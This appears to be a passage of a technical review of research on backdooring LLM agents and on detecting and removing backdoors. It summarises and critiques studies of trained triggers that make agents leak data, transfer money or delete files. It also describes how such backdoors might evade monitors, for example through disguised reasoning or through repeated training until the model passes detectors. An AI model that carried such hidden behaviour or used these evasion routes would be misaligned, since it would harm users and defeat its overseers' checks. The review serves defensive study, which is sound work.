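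Differences in scoring probably widen the gap too. Boisvert and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent makes the malicious call at any point in a task, so an agent that meets the trigger on several pages has several chances to make it. If a backdoor worked in 20% of encounters, independently, five encounters per task would give an ASR of about 67%. Zhan and colleagues give the agent one chance and always take its most probable next command. Running the coding agents on complete tasks would show how much of the difference comes from scoring.

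These uncertainties limit how far a developer can rely on ordinary fine-tuning as a safeguard. The coding results show that fine-tuning can remove most of a backdoor, but the training was long and used closely related tasks, and the attacker had not prepared for it. These results do not cover methods designed to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

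## Detecting a backdoored agent

Later training may not remove a backdoor, so developers need a way to detect whether an agent has one. An auditor can examine the model before deployment, or a monitor can watch the agent as it works and flag suspicious behaviour. *LLM agents security duality* notes that there are still few defences designed specifically for agents, so researchers have mostly tried methods first developed for classifiers and chatbots.

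### Internal states and weights

As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A trigger may push these numbers into an unusual range even if the text the agent writes looks ordinary. In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested this idea on their two sneaker backdoors, using a detector called DAN from earlier work on text classifiers. It measures how far the hidden state $z$ of the agent's reasoning lies from the states in clean runs. If the clean states have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance is

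$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

A deviation raises the score more in directions where clean states hardly vary. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of clean validation samples would exceed it. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Trigger | Does the defender know when it appears? | AUROC | Poisoned samples missed |
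|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | No | 74% | 95–96% |
| | Yes | 81–82% | 83–91% |
| In the search results | No | 62–65% | 100% |
| | Yes | 68–69% | 100% |

When the trigger was in the search results, poisoned reasoning tended to be more unusual than clean reasoning, but it never crossed the detection threshold. Yang and colleagues point out that the payload is only a short phrase in a long passage of reasoning.

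Newer detectors measure more than one distance. *TMT* (2026), which monitors robots controlled by vision-language models, also learns how hidden states normally change from one layer to the next. Kou and colleagues' check for screen agents tests whether the instruction determines the agent's click. They suggest extending the check to agents that read accessibility trees, and approximating it with repeated queries when the model's weights are unavailable.

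*Watch the Weights* (2025) starts from what fine-tuning changed in the model. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and splits the difference into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The directions with the largest $s_i$ account for most of the change. If fine-tuning taught the model a hidden behaviour, its hidden states may align unusually with one of these directions when the behaviour is active. The method records the normal range of alignment on clean tasks and flags any task whose alignment falls outside that range. The method doesn't require access to the training data or knowledge of the trigger.

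Boisvert and colleagues tried this on their backdoored base models. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of clean tasks on τ-bench and 100% on WebArena, so it could barely distinguish attacks from clean tasks.

The researchers attribute the false alarms to the data they used to set the normal range. For τ-bench, they used 1,000 samples from their clean fine-tuning data. At most 7% of these were airline conversations and the rest were general examples of tool use, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. This explanation fits WebArena less well, because its 10,000 calibration recordings came from the same websites as the tasks. The recordings may have differed in format, or the method may make too many comparisons. If a task involved 60 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 95% of clean tasks would trigger at least one. A fairer test would calibrate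 the method on a clean agent doing the same tasks in the same harness.

The subtraction also has to use a copy of the model from before the attack, because a developer who fine-tunes a poisoned download and then subtracts that download will see only their own changes.

Some methods examine the weights without running the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. Its teams found that weight analysis was fast and effective on small models when they had reference sets for comparison. It was much weaker on large models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

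### Guardrails and model judges

A monitor can inspect what an agent reads and does without access to its weights. Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrail models, each of which ended the task at the first alarm. They set up Llama Firewall to check for injections, insecure code and invisible characters, and Granite Guardian to check for jailbreaks and harmful or unethical behaviour.

At a 50% poison rate, the 7-billion-parameter shop agent leaked data in every triggered trial, whichever guardrail was running. The browsing agent's attack success rate fell from 100% to 93.9% with Llama Firewall and 95.2% with Granite Guardian. The guardrails probably failed for the same reason they failed to screen the datasets.

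Small changes in these rates mean little. On airline tasks, one agent's attack success rate rose from 82.1% to 87.6% when Llama Firewall was running, although a guardrail that only stops tasks can hardly cause more attacks. The largest reduction, from 54.6% to 36.8%, was for a 3-billion-parameter agent, also on airline tasks.

The researchers also had three models of the GPT-5 family judge the agents.

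| Judge | WebArena, attacks detected | WebArena, clean flagged | τ-bench, attacks detected | τ-bench, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

When used to judge an agent's actions, GPT-5 mini detected attacks perfectly in the browser but was useless on τ-bench. The largest model tested missed most attacks in both settings. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the context of each action.

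That is plausible, but the judges also had different instructions. The WebArena prompt included an instruction to look for attempts to send data out, and the τ-bench prompt did not. Neither included an instruction to check whether an action served the user's request, the comparison the researchers consider essential. The browser attack was also easier to spot, because ordinary browsing recordings presumably contain no outbound calls. A rule that blocked every such call might have done as well as GPT-5 mini.

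The τ-bench figures may also come from very few attacks. The paper gives no counts, but 87.5% and 23.1% match 7 out of 8 and 3 out of 13, and neither percentage fits the full number of test runs. False alarms may have ended many conversations before the attack could happen, which would help explain how GPT-5 mini flagged 89% of clean tasks but no attacks.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a judge with a high detection rate can be useless if triggers are rare. Let $b$ be the share of tasks that contain the trigger, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine, is

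$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

Suppose one task in 1,000 is triggered and the judge performs like GPT-5 nano on τ-bench:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.875}{0.001 \times 0.875 + 0.999 \times 0.593} \approx 0.0015.$$

If 0.1% of tasks were triggered, then in 100,000 tasks the judge would catch about 88 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 59,200 clean tasks. Only 0.15% of its alarms would be genuine, compared with 0.1% of tasks picked at random, so an alarm would add very little information.

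For at least half of the alarms to be genuine at this detection rate, the judge could flag no more than about 0.09% of clean tasks. The WebArena experiment is too small to show that GPT-5 mini meets this standard. Even if it raised no false alarms in 165 independent tasks, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1.8%, and at that rate only about 5% of alarms would be genuine.

An operator could learn more from the same alarms by grouping them by the address an agent contacts, as a developer could when screening training data.

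### Unusual patterns in the log

A monitor can compare the statistics of whole runs instead of asking a model to judge each action. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) described each run by 51 numbers, such as measures of the length of pauses, the order of actions, the variety of tools and the amount of data moved. The dataset contained 1,198 runs, half of them with an attack, by agents built on six models.

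A classifier trained on runs of one model was right 92.7% of the time on new runs of that model, but only 49.2% of the time on other models, which is no better than guessing. Timing varied most between models. When Sanna trained one classifier on runs of all six models, with each run's model as an input, it was right 90.6% of the time. If one run in 1,000 were attacked, and this classifier made errors equally often on clean and attacked runs, about 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

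Backdoors trained into a model may be harder to catch than the attacks Sanna simulated with malicious examples in the prompt and with tampered tools. Sanna also counted a run as an attack only if at least two of its measurements clearly differed from normal, so the dataset left out the subtlest attacks. A shop agent that makes one extra call during a keyboard exchange might not meet that condition.

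### Comparing the reasoning with the action and the request

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, look for contradictions between what the user asked, what the agent thought and what it did. Their method, ReAgent, makes two checks:

1. At each step, a model decides whether the action matches the thought before it.
2. After the task, the model reads only the agent's thoughts, reconstructs the request they seem to answer and compares it with the real one.

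Together, the two checks are meant to catch an attack whether or not it shows in the agent's reasoning. If the agent thinks about an exchange but deletes a file, the first check finds the mismatch. If it also thinks about deleting the file, the deletion appears in the reconstructed request.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on data, half of which was poisoned. When triggered, the agents deleted text files or database rows, or favoured one brand of sneakers. The ranges below cover the three models.

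| Task | Where the malicious behaviour appears | Attacks that escaped detection | Clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Thought and action | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| | Action only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | Thought and action | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| | Action only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| WebShop | Thought and action | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| | Action only | 10–48% | 12–22% |

ReAgent did much better than asking the agent to rephrase the request first, which let 84 to 99% of database and shopping attacks through. On shell tasks with the stronger GPT-4o, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks and flagged 6% of clean tasks. At those rates, if one task in 1,000 contained a trigger, about one alarm in 70 would be genuine.

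Many false alarms came from harmless differences in wording. For example, the model might reconstruct a limit of "below $40.00" as "within my price range" and treat the difference as a contradiction. In one comparison, asking the model to explain each decision cut false alarms from 38% to 6% and undetected attacks from 14% to 10%.

The second check runs only after the task ends, which is too late to save deleted files. Both checks also depend on the agent's reasoning, which an attacker can write into the poisoned recordings. Suppose the shop agent writes, "The exchange rules require me to register the customer's address," and then sends the address to the attacker. ReAgent would probably miss this attack, because the thought matches the action and the reconstructed request is still a keyboard exchange.

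Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent may miss a backdoored purchase that is consistent with the request, such as one brand of sneakers when the user asked for sneakers. ReAgent still caught many of these purchases. In at least one printed example, it did so because the brand name appeared in the reconstructed request. An attacker could train the agent to justify the purchase by size or price rather than brand. Disguising the reasoning might weaken the attack, since the coding backdoors nearly disappeared without reasoning that named the trigger, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

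By default, the agent's own model runs the checks. This is convenient, but an attacker who trained the model could also have trained it to approve the payload. Using a separate model would avoid this problem.

### Token probabilities

BackdoorAgent, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, covers four kinds of agent, which answer questions, write code, browse the web or drive a simulated car. Its seven attacks tamper with the agent's planning, memory or tools. The average success rate for each model family ranged from 39 to 78% for attacks on memory, 23 to 60% for attacks on tools, and 10 to 44% for attacks on planning.

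Task accuracy often gave no warning. In one case, a coding agent carried out the attack in 88.3% of triggered runs and still solved 75.9% of its tasks, compared with 78.5% without an attack. The researchers therefore tested a signal from CleanGen, a defence for chatbots that compares the suspect model with a reference model. For a token $y_t$ after history $h_t$, the comparison can take the form

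$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}.$$

A backdoored model should assign its payload a much higher probability than the reference model does, which makes the ratio large. In the agents, the payload's tokens had only slightly higher probabilities on average than other tokens, and the difference varied between tasks. A detector based on this signal was only modestly better than chance. Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent's long sequence of plans, retrieved documents and tool results dilutes the signal.

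A simpler possible explanation is that a reference model reading the same poisoned memory responds in much the same way, so the ratio stays near one. Most of these attacks changed what the model read while it was running and left its weights unchanged, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the signal would reveal a backdoor trained into the weights.

Raising a model's temperature can also help an auditor provoke a trained backdoor without its trigger. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how often they pick unlikely ones. If a model has two options and gives the malicious one a probability of one in a million at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 increases this to about one in a thousand. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Pallakonda and colleagues could detect their hidden uploads by this kind of probing, as well as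 by auditing the weights.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

An auditor who finds the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor instead of inferring it from odd behaviour. Reese and colleagues say that working backwards from a model to its trigger was arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions. But it takes a lot of computing power, and they consider the problem unsolved for large language models because there are too many possible inputs.

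To test searches for backdoors, Hughes, Xing and colleagues created about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (*ToxScreen*, 2026). The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a negative tone or disparage a particular person. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

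One method adds each of about 24,000 candidate strings to roughly 150 prompts and ranks the strings by how often they produce the backdoor behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to construct a string never found the trigger. They instead produced general jailbreaks, which make the model misbehave without using the backdoor.

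The ranking results show only that an auditor can often recognise a trigger after trying it, because the researchers put the real trigger on the list and tested every string in the position used during training. Finding a trigger is harder. The difference is small for a single-token trigger, since an auditor could try the whole vocabulary, but with 24,000 tokens there are already 576 million possible two-token triggers.

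Jailbreaks also confuse the ranking. On one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random strings flipped the label, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. To tell triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how closely the input and the weights interact in producing a behaviour such as refusal. If $B$ is the strength of that behaviour inside the model, $x$ the input and $\theta$ the weights, they calculate

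$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with string } c)}{\sigma_1(x)}.$$

A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should make the ratio $\rho$ low. The ratio was low for most planted triggers but not for most jailbreak strings, so filtering by it removed many false hits from the shortlist. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another.

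An auditor may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor, because similar inputs can also activate it. A backdoor trained on various names for one US president also activated for two other presidents, up to 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues' agent, which was backdoored to respond to requests for sneakers, also did so for a few requests for shoes.

The models in this benchmark are chatbots and classifiers, so the results do not show that the search works on agents. An agent's trigger can be a file name, a notification or a paragraph on a web page, and the coding backdoor restricted to Claude Code would stay inactive in any other harness. The search would also take much more computation. Testing 24,000 strings on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million replies, and each reply would become a multi-step task if the payload appeared only after several steps.

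A search for triggers should produce fewer false hits in an agent than in a chatbot. Random strings often make a chatbot misbehave, but they would rarely make an agent send data to an unfamiliar server. The search is therefore most promising for short text triggers that lead directly to a conspicuous tool call, though the auditor would still have to guess what kind of call to look for.

### What the defender needs, and attackers who adapt

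| Method | What the defender needs | Test against an attacker who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states | Weights and clean runs | None |
| *Watch the Weights*, on agents | Weights from before and after the attack, and clean runs of similar tasks | None |
| Guardrails and GPT-5 judges | The agent's observations and actions | None |
| Statistics of whole runs | Full logs with timings, and labelled clean and attacked runs | None |
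| ReAgent | The request and a full log of thoughts and actions | Two kinds of backdoor, but no disguised reasoning |
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities and a reference model | None |
| Ranking possible triggers | The model, a specific behaviour to look for and a list that includes the trigger | Evasive training, but no detection results |

The evasive training in the last row teaches the model to respond to the trigger while closely matching the original model on clean inputs. This should remove the side effects that some detectors rely on. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors against refusal worked only about 9% of the time after this training, compared with 39% after ordinary training, and that the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability. Backdoors that changed the tone still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models. The researchers did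 not report whether any detector missed these backdoors.

An attacker who publishes a finished model can adapt to detectors most easily, because they can run every public detector on the model first and keep training it until it passes. An attacker who only supplies poisoned recordings never sees the victim's finished model, so they would have to test on a substitute.

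## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

A developer who knows the trigger can train against it by inserting it into ordinary recordings, keeping the correct actions and fine-tuning the model on the result.

When the trigger was known, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) removed 99% of the backdoor from vision-language models on average and kept 96% of their accuracy on clean inputs. It needed only a small set of triggered examples.

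A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot write such examples. Ordinary clean fine-tuning doesn't need them, but it removes only some backdoors, and searching for the trigger is practical mainly for short strings. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method in which the defender trains a second backdoor into the suspect model, using a trigger they choose, and then makes the model unlearn it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. The researchers call the installation defensive poisoning and the unlearning decontamination.

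### One backdoor through three phases

All the experiments used Qwen3-8B on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents use tools for everyday errands, office work and banking. A trigger could be the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. The seven payloads included transferring money, changing a password and sending out a file. Once installed, most backdoors worked almost every time the trigger was present and never activated without it.

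In one example, the attacker's backdoor made the agent transfer money whenever the user connected from a certain range of addresses. The defender, who knew nothing about this backdoor, trained the model to send out a file whenever a request was in formal language. This gave the model a second harmful backdoor, which the defender could activate at will, and may or may not have disabled the first. The defender then fine-tuned the model to behave normally on formal requests. After that, the agent did only the user's task, even when the user connected from an address in the attacker's range.

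The paper describes the defender's payload as benign, but in the experiments it came from the same list of seven payloads as the attacker's. A real defender would presumably choose a harmless one.

### What defensive poisoning does to the original backdoor

The researchers combined many backdoors in this way, for a total of 115 experiments. The attacker and defender always used different triggers and payloads. In 15 experiments, the defensive backdoor failed to install, which a defender would notice because they know its trigger. The paper's figure of about 56% erased is for the other 100.

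| Outcome after defensive poisoning | What the original trigger does | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | It sets off the original payload in less than 5% of trials, and the model mostly stops announcing it | 56 |
| Rerouted | The model still announces it in at least half of trials but performs the original payload in at most 5% | 19 |
| Partly preserved | Mostly cases in between, where the original payload is weaker but not gone | 10 |
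| Persistent | It sets off the original payload in at least half of trials | 15 |

The announcements come from the poisoned recordings, in which the agent writes a fixed sentence about the trigger before carrying out the payload. They let the researchers measure whether the model recognises a trigger separately from whether it acts on it.

"Rerouted" is supposed to mean that the original trigger now sets off the defender's payload. But the counting rule doesn't check this, and the trigger set off that payload in at least half of trials in only 8 of the 19 cases. Conversely, some backdoors counted as erased had lost their announcement, but their triggers still set off the defender's payload.

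When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original backdoor never persisted, probably because all triggers of one type share the same announcement. The trigger leads to the announcement and the announcement leads to the payload, as is probably also the case in Syros and colleagues' coding agents. Defensive poisoning teaches the model to follow the shared announcement with a new payload, so the old trigger also leads to the new payload. Among the 19 rerouted cases, the new payload took over in 6 of 10 pairs with triggers of the same type and 2 of 9 pairs with different types. But a real attacker would write their own announcement or none at all, and a defender who happened to pick the same type of trigger would not reproduce it. The finding may therefore depend more on the shared announcement than on the type of trigger.

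### What unlearning adds

Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of unlearning. In one, the recorded agent ignores the defender's trigger and does the user's task. In the other, it announces the trigger, declines to carry out the payload and then does the task.

| Recorded behaviour | Runs | Original ASR below 5% afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trigger | 22 | 21 |
| Announces the trigger and declines | 18 | 14 |

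The paper reports that unlearning removed nearly all the backdoors that had survived defensive poisoning. Unlearning succeeded in 35 of 40 runs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because relatively few of the backdoors in the sample had survived. A rerouted backdoor, for example, has an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% before unlearning starts. The tests are also small, with only 16 to 40 triggered tasks per model for many triggers. Zero attacks in 26 independent trials is compatible with a true ASR of about 11%.

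A bigger gap is that Huang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of clean data without a defensive backdoor. Half of the recordings used for defensive poisoning are clean, and the model goes through them twice, so ordinary forgetting could explain some of the erasures. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) included such a control for language models without tools. Clean training had no effect on the backdoors, while unlearning one backdoor often suppressed others. But the training lasted only 20 steps, so this result doesn't rule out forgetting in the longer agent experiments.

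### Backdoors that are harder to remove

An attacker can install several backdoors in case one fails. When Huang and colleagues trained two to four into the same model, defensive poisoning erased the original backdoor in 28 of 78 combinations (36%), compared with 56% for single backdoors. Most of the increase in surviving backdoors came from ones that were rerouted or partly preserved. The 78 combinations are not independent tests because several share a poisoned model, but a drop of 20 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

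Unlearning the defensive backdoor then left the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. If each backdoor independently had that chance of removal, the treatment would remove all four from a model about 67% of the time.

The researchers also considered a defender who has found one of the attacker's triggers. Unlearning that backdoor directly also removed 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models (87%). Unlearning the backdoor triggered by a network address helped least. In one model, a money-transfer backdoor with a French trigger still worked every time afterwards.

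The teacher that produced the poisoned recordings may matter too. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived defensive poisoning with an ASR of 54 to 77% and rebuilt them with recordings from Qwen3.7-Max instead of Kimi-K2.5. The new versions worked just as well before defensive poisoning, which erased four of the five. This could be partly a selection effect, because the researchers chose the five strongest survivors, and some of these might also have disappeared in a repeat with the original teacher.

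None of these attackers designed a backdoor to resist defensive poisoning. An attacker who can design one to survive ordinary fine-tuning could presumably design one to survive defensive poisoning.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

After the unlearning that kept the announcement, all three models for which the researchers report recognition still announced the defender's trigger every time but no longer performed its payload. A model can therefore recognize a trigger without acting on it, so the absence of an attack does not prove that the model has forgotten the trigger. In this case, however, the recordings had taught the models exactly this combination of recognizing the trigger and not acting on it.

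To look for leftover recognition of the attacker's trigger, the researchers used a method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words the hidden state $z_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ makes more likely:

$$\text{word scores} = U\,\bar J_\ell\, z_\ell, \qquad \bar J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_{\text{final}}}{\partial z_\ell}\right].$$

$\bar J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer, and $U$ converts the final state into a score for each word.

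In the money-transfer example, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 of the poisoned model. After treatment, words from a normal reply dominated the final layers, but a few trigger-related words remained among the ten strongest. Huang and colleagues interpret these remaining words as traces of awareness of the original trigger.

This evidence is weak. Before treatment, trigger-related words were also prominent when the user connected from a harmless address and the backdoor stayed inactive, so their presence doesn't show that the model has detected a trigger. The paper doesn't show results for the treated model on a harmless address, which are needed for comparison. The researchers also calculated $\bar J_\ell$ from the backdoor and unlearning recordings, which are full of such words.

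If real traces remain, they could make the backdoor easier to restore. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate in a model treated by pruning. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes an attack that reactivates a backdoor using only queries to the treated model. However, a trigger that the model recognises but doesn't act on does no harm, and an attacker who has published a model usually cannot retrain the defender's copy. The risk is greater if the defender later fine-tunes on public recordings that the same attacker can contribute to. Huang and colleagues did not try to reactivate the backdoor in any of their treated agents.

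### How similar the two backdoors have to be

Experiments on chatbots help explain why unlearning one backdoor can remove another. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured the average change that a trigger $t$ causes in the hidden state:

$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[z_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - z_\ell(x)\big].$$

For two backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests, these changes pointed in similar directions in the middle and later layers. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. Training that blocks one change would then also block much of the other.

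The method largely failed when the backdoors had different goals. The researchers installed and then unlearned a backdoor that made the model insult users, while the unknown one made it answer harmful requests. The ASR of the unknown backdoor fell from 80% to 62% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 83% to 48% in Qwen2.5 7B, but did not fall in a Mistral model. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, unlearning a backdoor that made the model switch to German also removed one that made it switch to French, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived most attempts to remove them by unlearning other backdoors.

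Two other studies are more optimistic. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) used strings of random words as the defensive payload and still removed backdoors that caused rude replies. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that the defender's training overwrites the response to the unknown trigger, so correcting the new response corrects it for both triggers. If so, rerouting is a useful intermediate step because it connects the unknown trigger to a payload the defender knows how to remove.

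The agent results are consistent with this, since most of the original backdoors disappeared even though the payloads always differed. But the backdoors had more in common than a real attacker's and defender's would. The same researchers built both sets from the same benchmark and put the same kind of announcement before each payload. In a fairer test, one team would build the attacker's backdoors and a second team would build the defender's without ever having seen the first team's recordings.

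### Pruning, other unlearning methods and trusted weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, in the hope that the backdoor depends on weights that ordinary tasks don't need. Li and colleagues, who developed the ReAgent detector, tried this on backdoored agents based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. After they pruned the 20% of weights closest to zero, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 69 to 77% on shell tasks, 95 to 97% on database tasks and 88 to 99% on shopping tasks. Fine-tuning a database agent on up to 3,000 general chat conversations left its ASR at 93% or more.

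Harsher pruning can work, but it can also badly damage the model. When Hughes and colleagues pruned chatbots heavily enough to cut the ASR of a backdoor that bypassed refusals to about 2%, the models scored only about 30% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Removing whole components instead of individual weights did less damage. A backdoor that made replies negative survived pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated.

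Iwahana and colleagues compared several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. BEEAR, an unlearning method, imitates an unknown trigger by disturbing the model's hidden states and trains the model to behave safely anyway.

| Treatment | ASR, random string as trigger | ASR, Shakespearean style | ASR, sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals without a trigger | 58% | 88% | 24% |
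| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Installing and unlearning a known backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR's best result came with a drop in conversation quality from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The comparison puts pruning at a disadvantage because pruning affected only the weights added during fine-tuning, about 0.15% of the model. The best-performing method also relies on knowing what the attacker wants the model to do, which for an agent could be any harmful use of any tool.

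Unlearning by gradient ascent makes an unwanted response less likely but doesn't specify a better one. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that the trigger can then produce a different wrong output, much like rerouting in agents. It instead proposes training the model to respond the same way with and without a trigger.

The most reliable remedy for a suspicious downloaded model is to discard it and fine-tune a trusted original on trusted recordings. This was possible for every agent in Huang and colleagues' experiments because the original Qwen3-8B is public, though they did not compare the cost. But the developer loses whatever the discarded model had learned, and the remedy fails if the recordings or the original are also poisoned.

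Fine-Mixing replaces some of the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes the result briefly. In Kim and Lee's tests on chatbots based on Qwen3-8B, it cut the attack success rate of rude-reply backdoors to 2% or less for three triggers but left it at 60% for the fourth. Their own method brought all four below 1%, but the chatbots then answered only 77 to 81% of clean requests correctly, compared with 85 to 88% after Fine-Mixing.

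### Treating a model that may be clean

The original Qwen3-8B completes only 50 to 69% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, depending on the type of task. On average, the treated agents stayed within that range, and the unlearning that ignores the trigger lowered the completion rate by about 4 percentage points. But installing a backdoor with the researchers' usual learning rate left two of seven models able to complete at most 4% of ordinary tasks. A defender can detect this damage without knowing the trigger.

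Developers would have to treat many models that have no backdoor, and in *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) recommend also measuring how much treatment harms those models. In their experiments on image classifiers, seven of eight defences lowered the accuracy of practically unpoisoned models by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points. Huang and colleagues did not treat a clean agent.

The treatment also adds a new danger to a clean agent. In 3 of the 40 unlearning runs, the defender's own payload still appeared in 1 to 2% of triggered trials. If the trigger were formal language and the agent handled 10,000 formal requests a day, that would mean 100 to 200 unwanted actions daily. The defender could avoid most of this risk by choosing a rare trigger and a harmless payload.

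The defender also cannot confirm that the treatment has worked. Testing their own trigger is not enough, because the defensive backdoor was almost gone in all 40 runs, including the five in which the attacker's backdoor still had an ASR of 5% or more. A defender could plant an additional test backdoor before the treatment and check whether it disappears. If it survived, the treatment would clearly be inadequate. But the attacker's backdoor might remain even if the test backdoor disappeared, because the test backdoor would come from the defender's own recordings and probably resemble the defensive backdoor more closely than the attacker's does.
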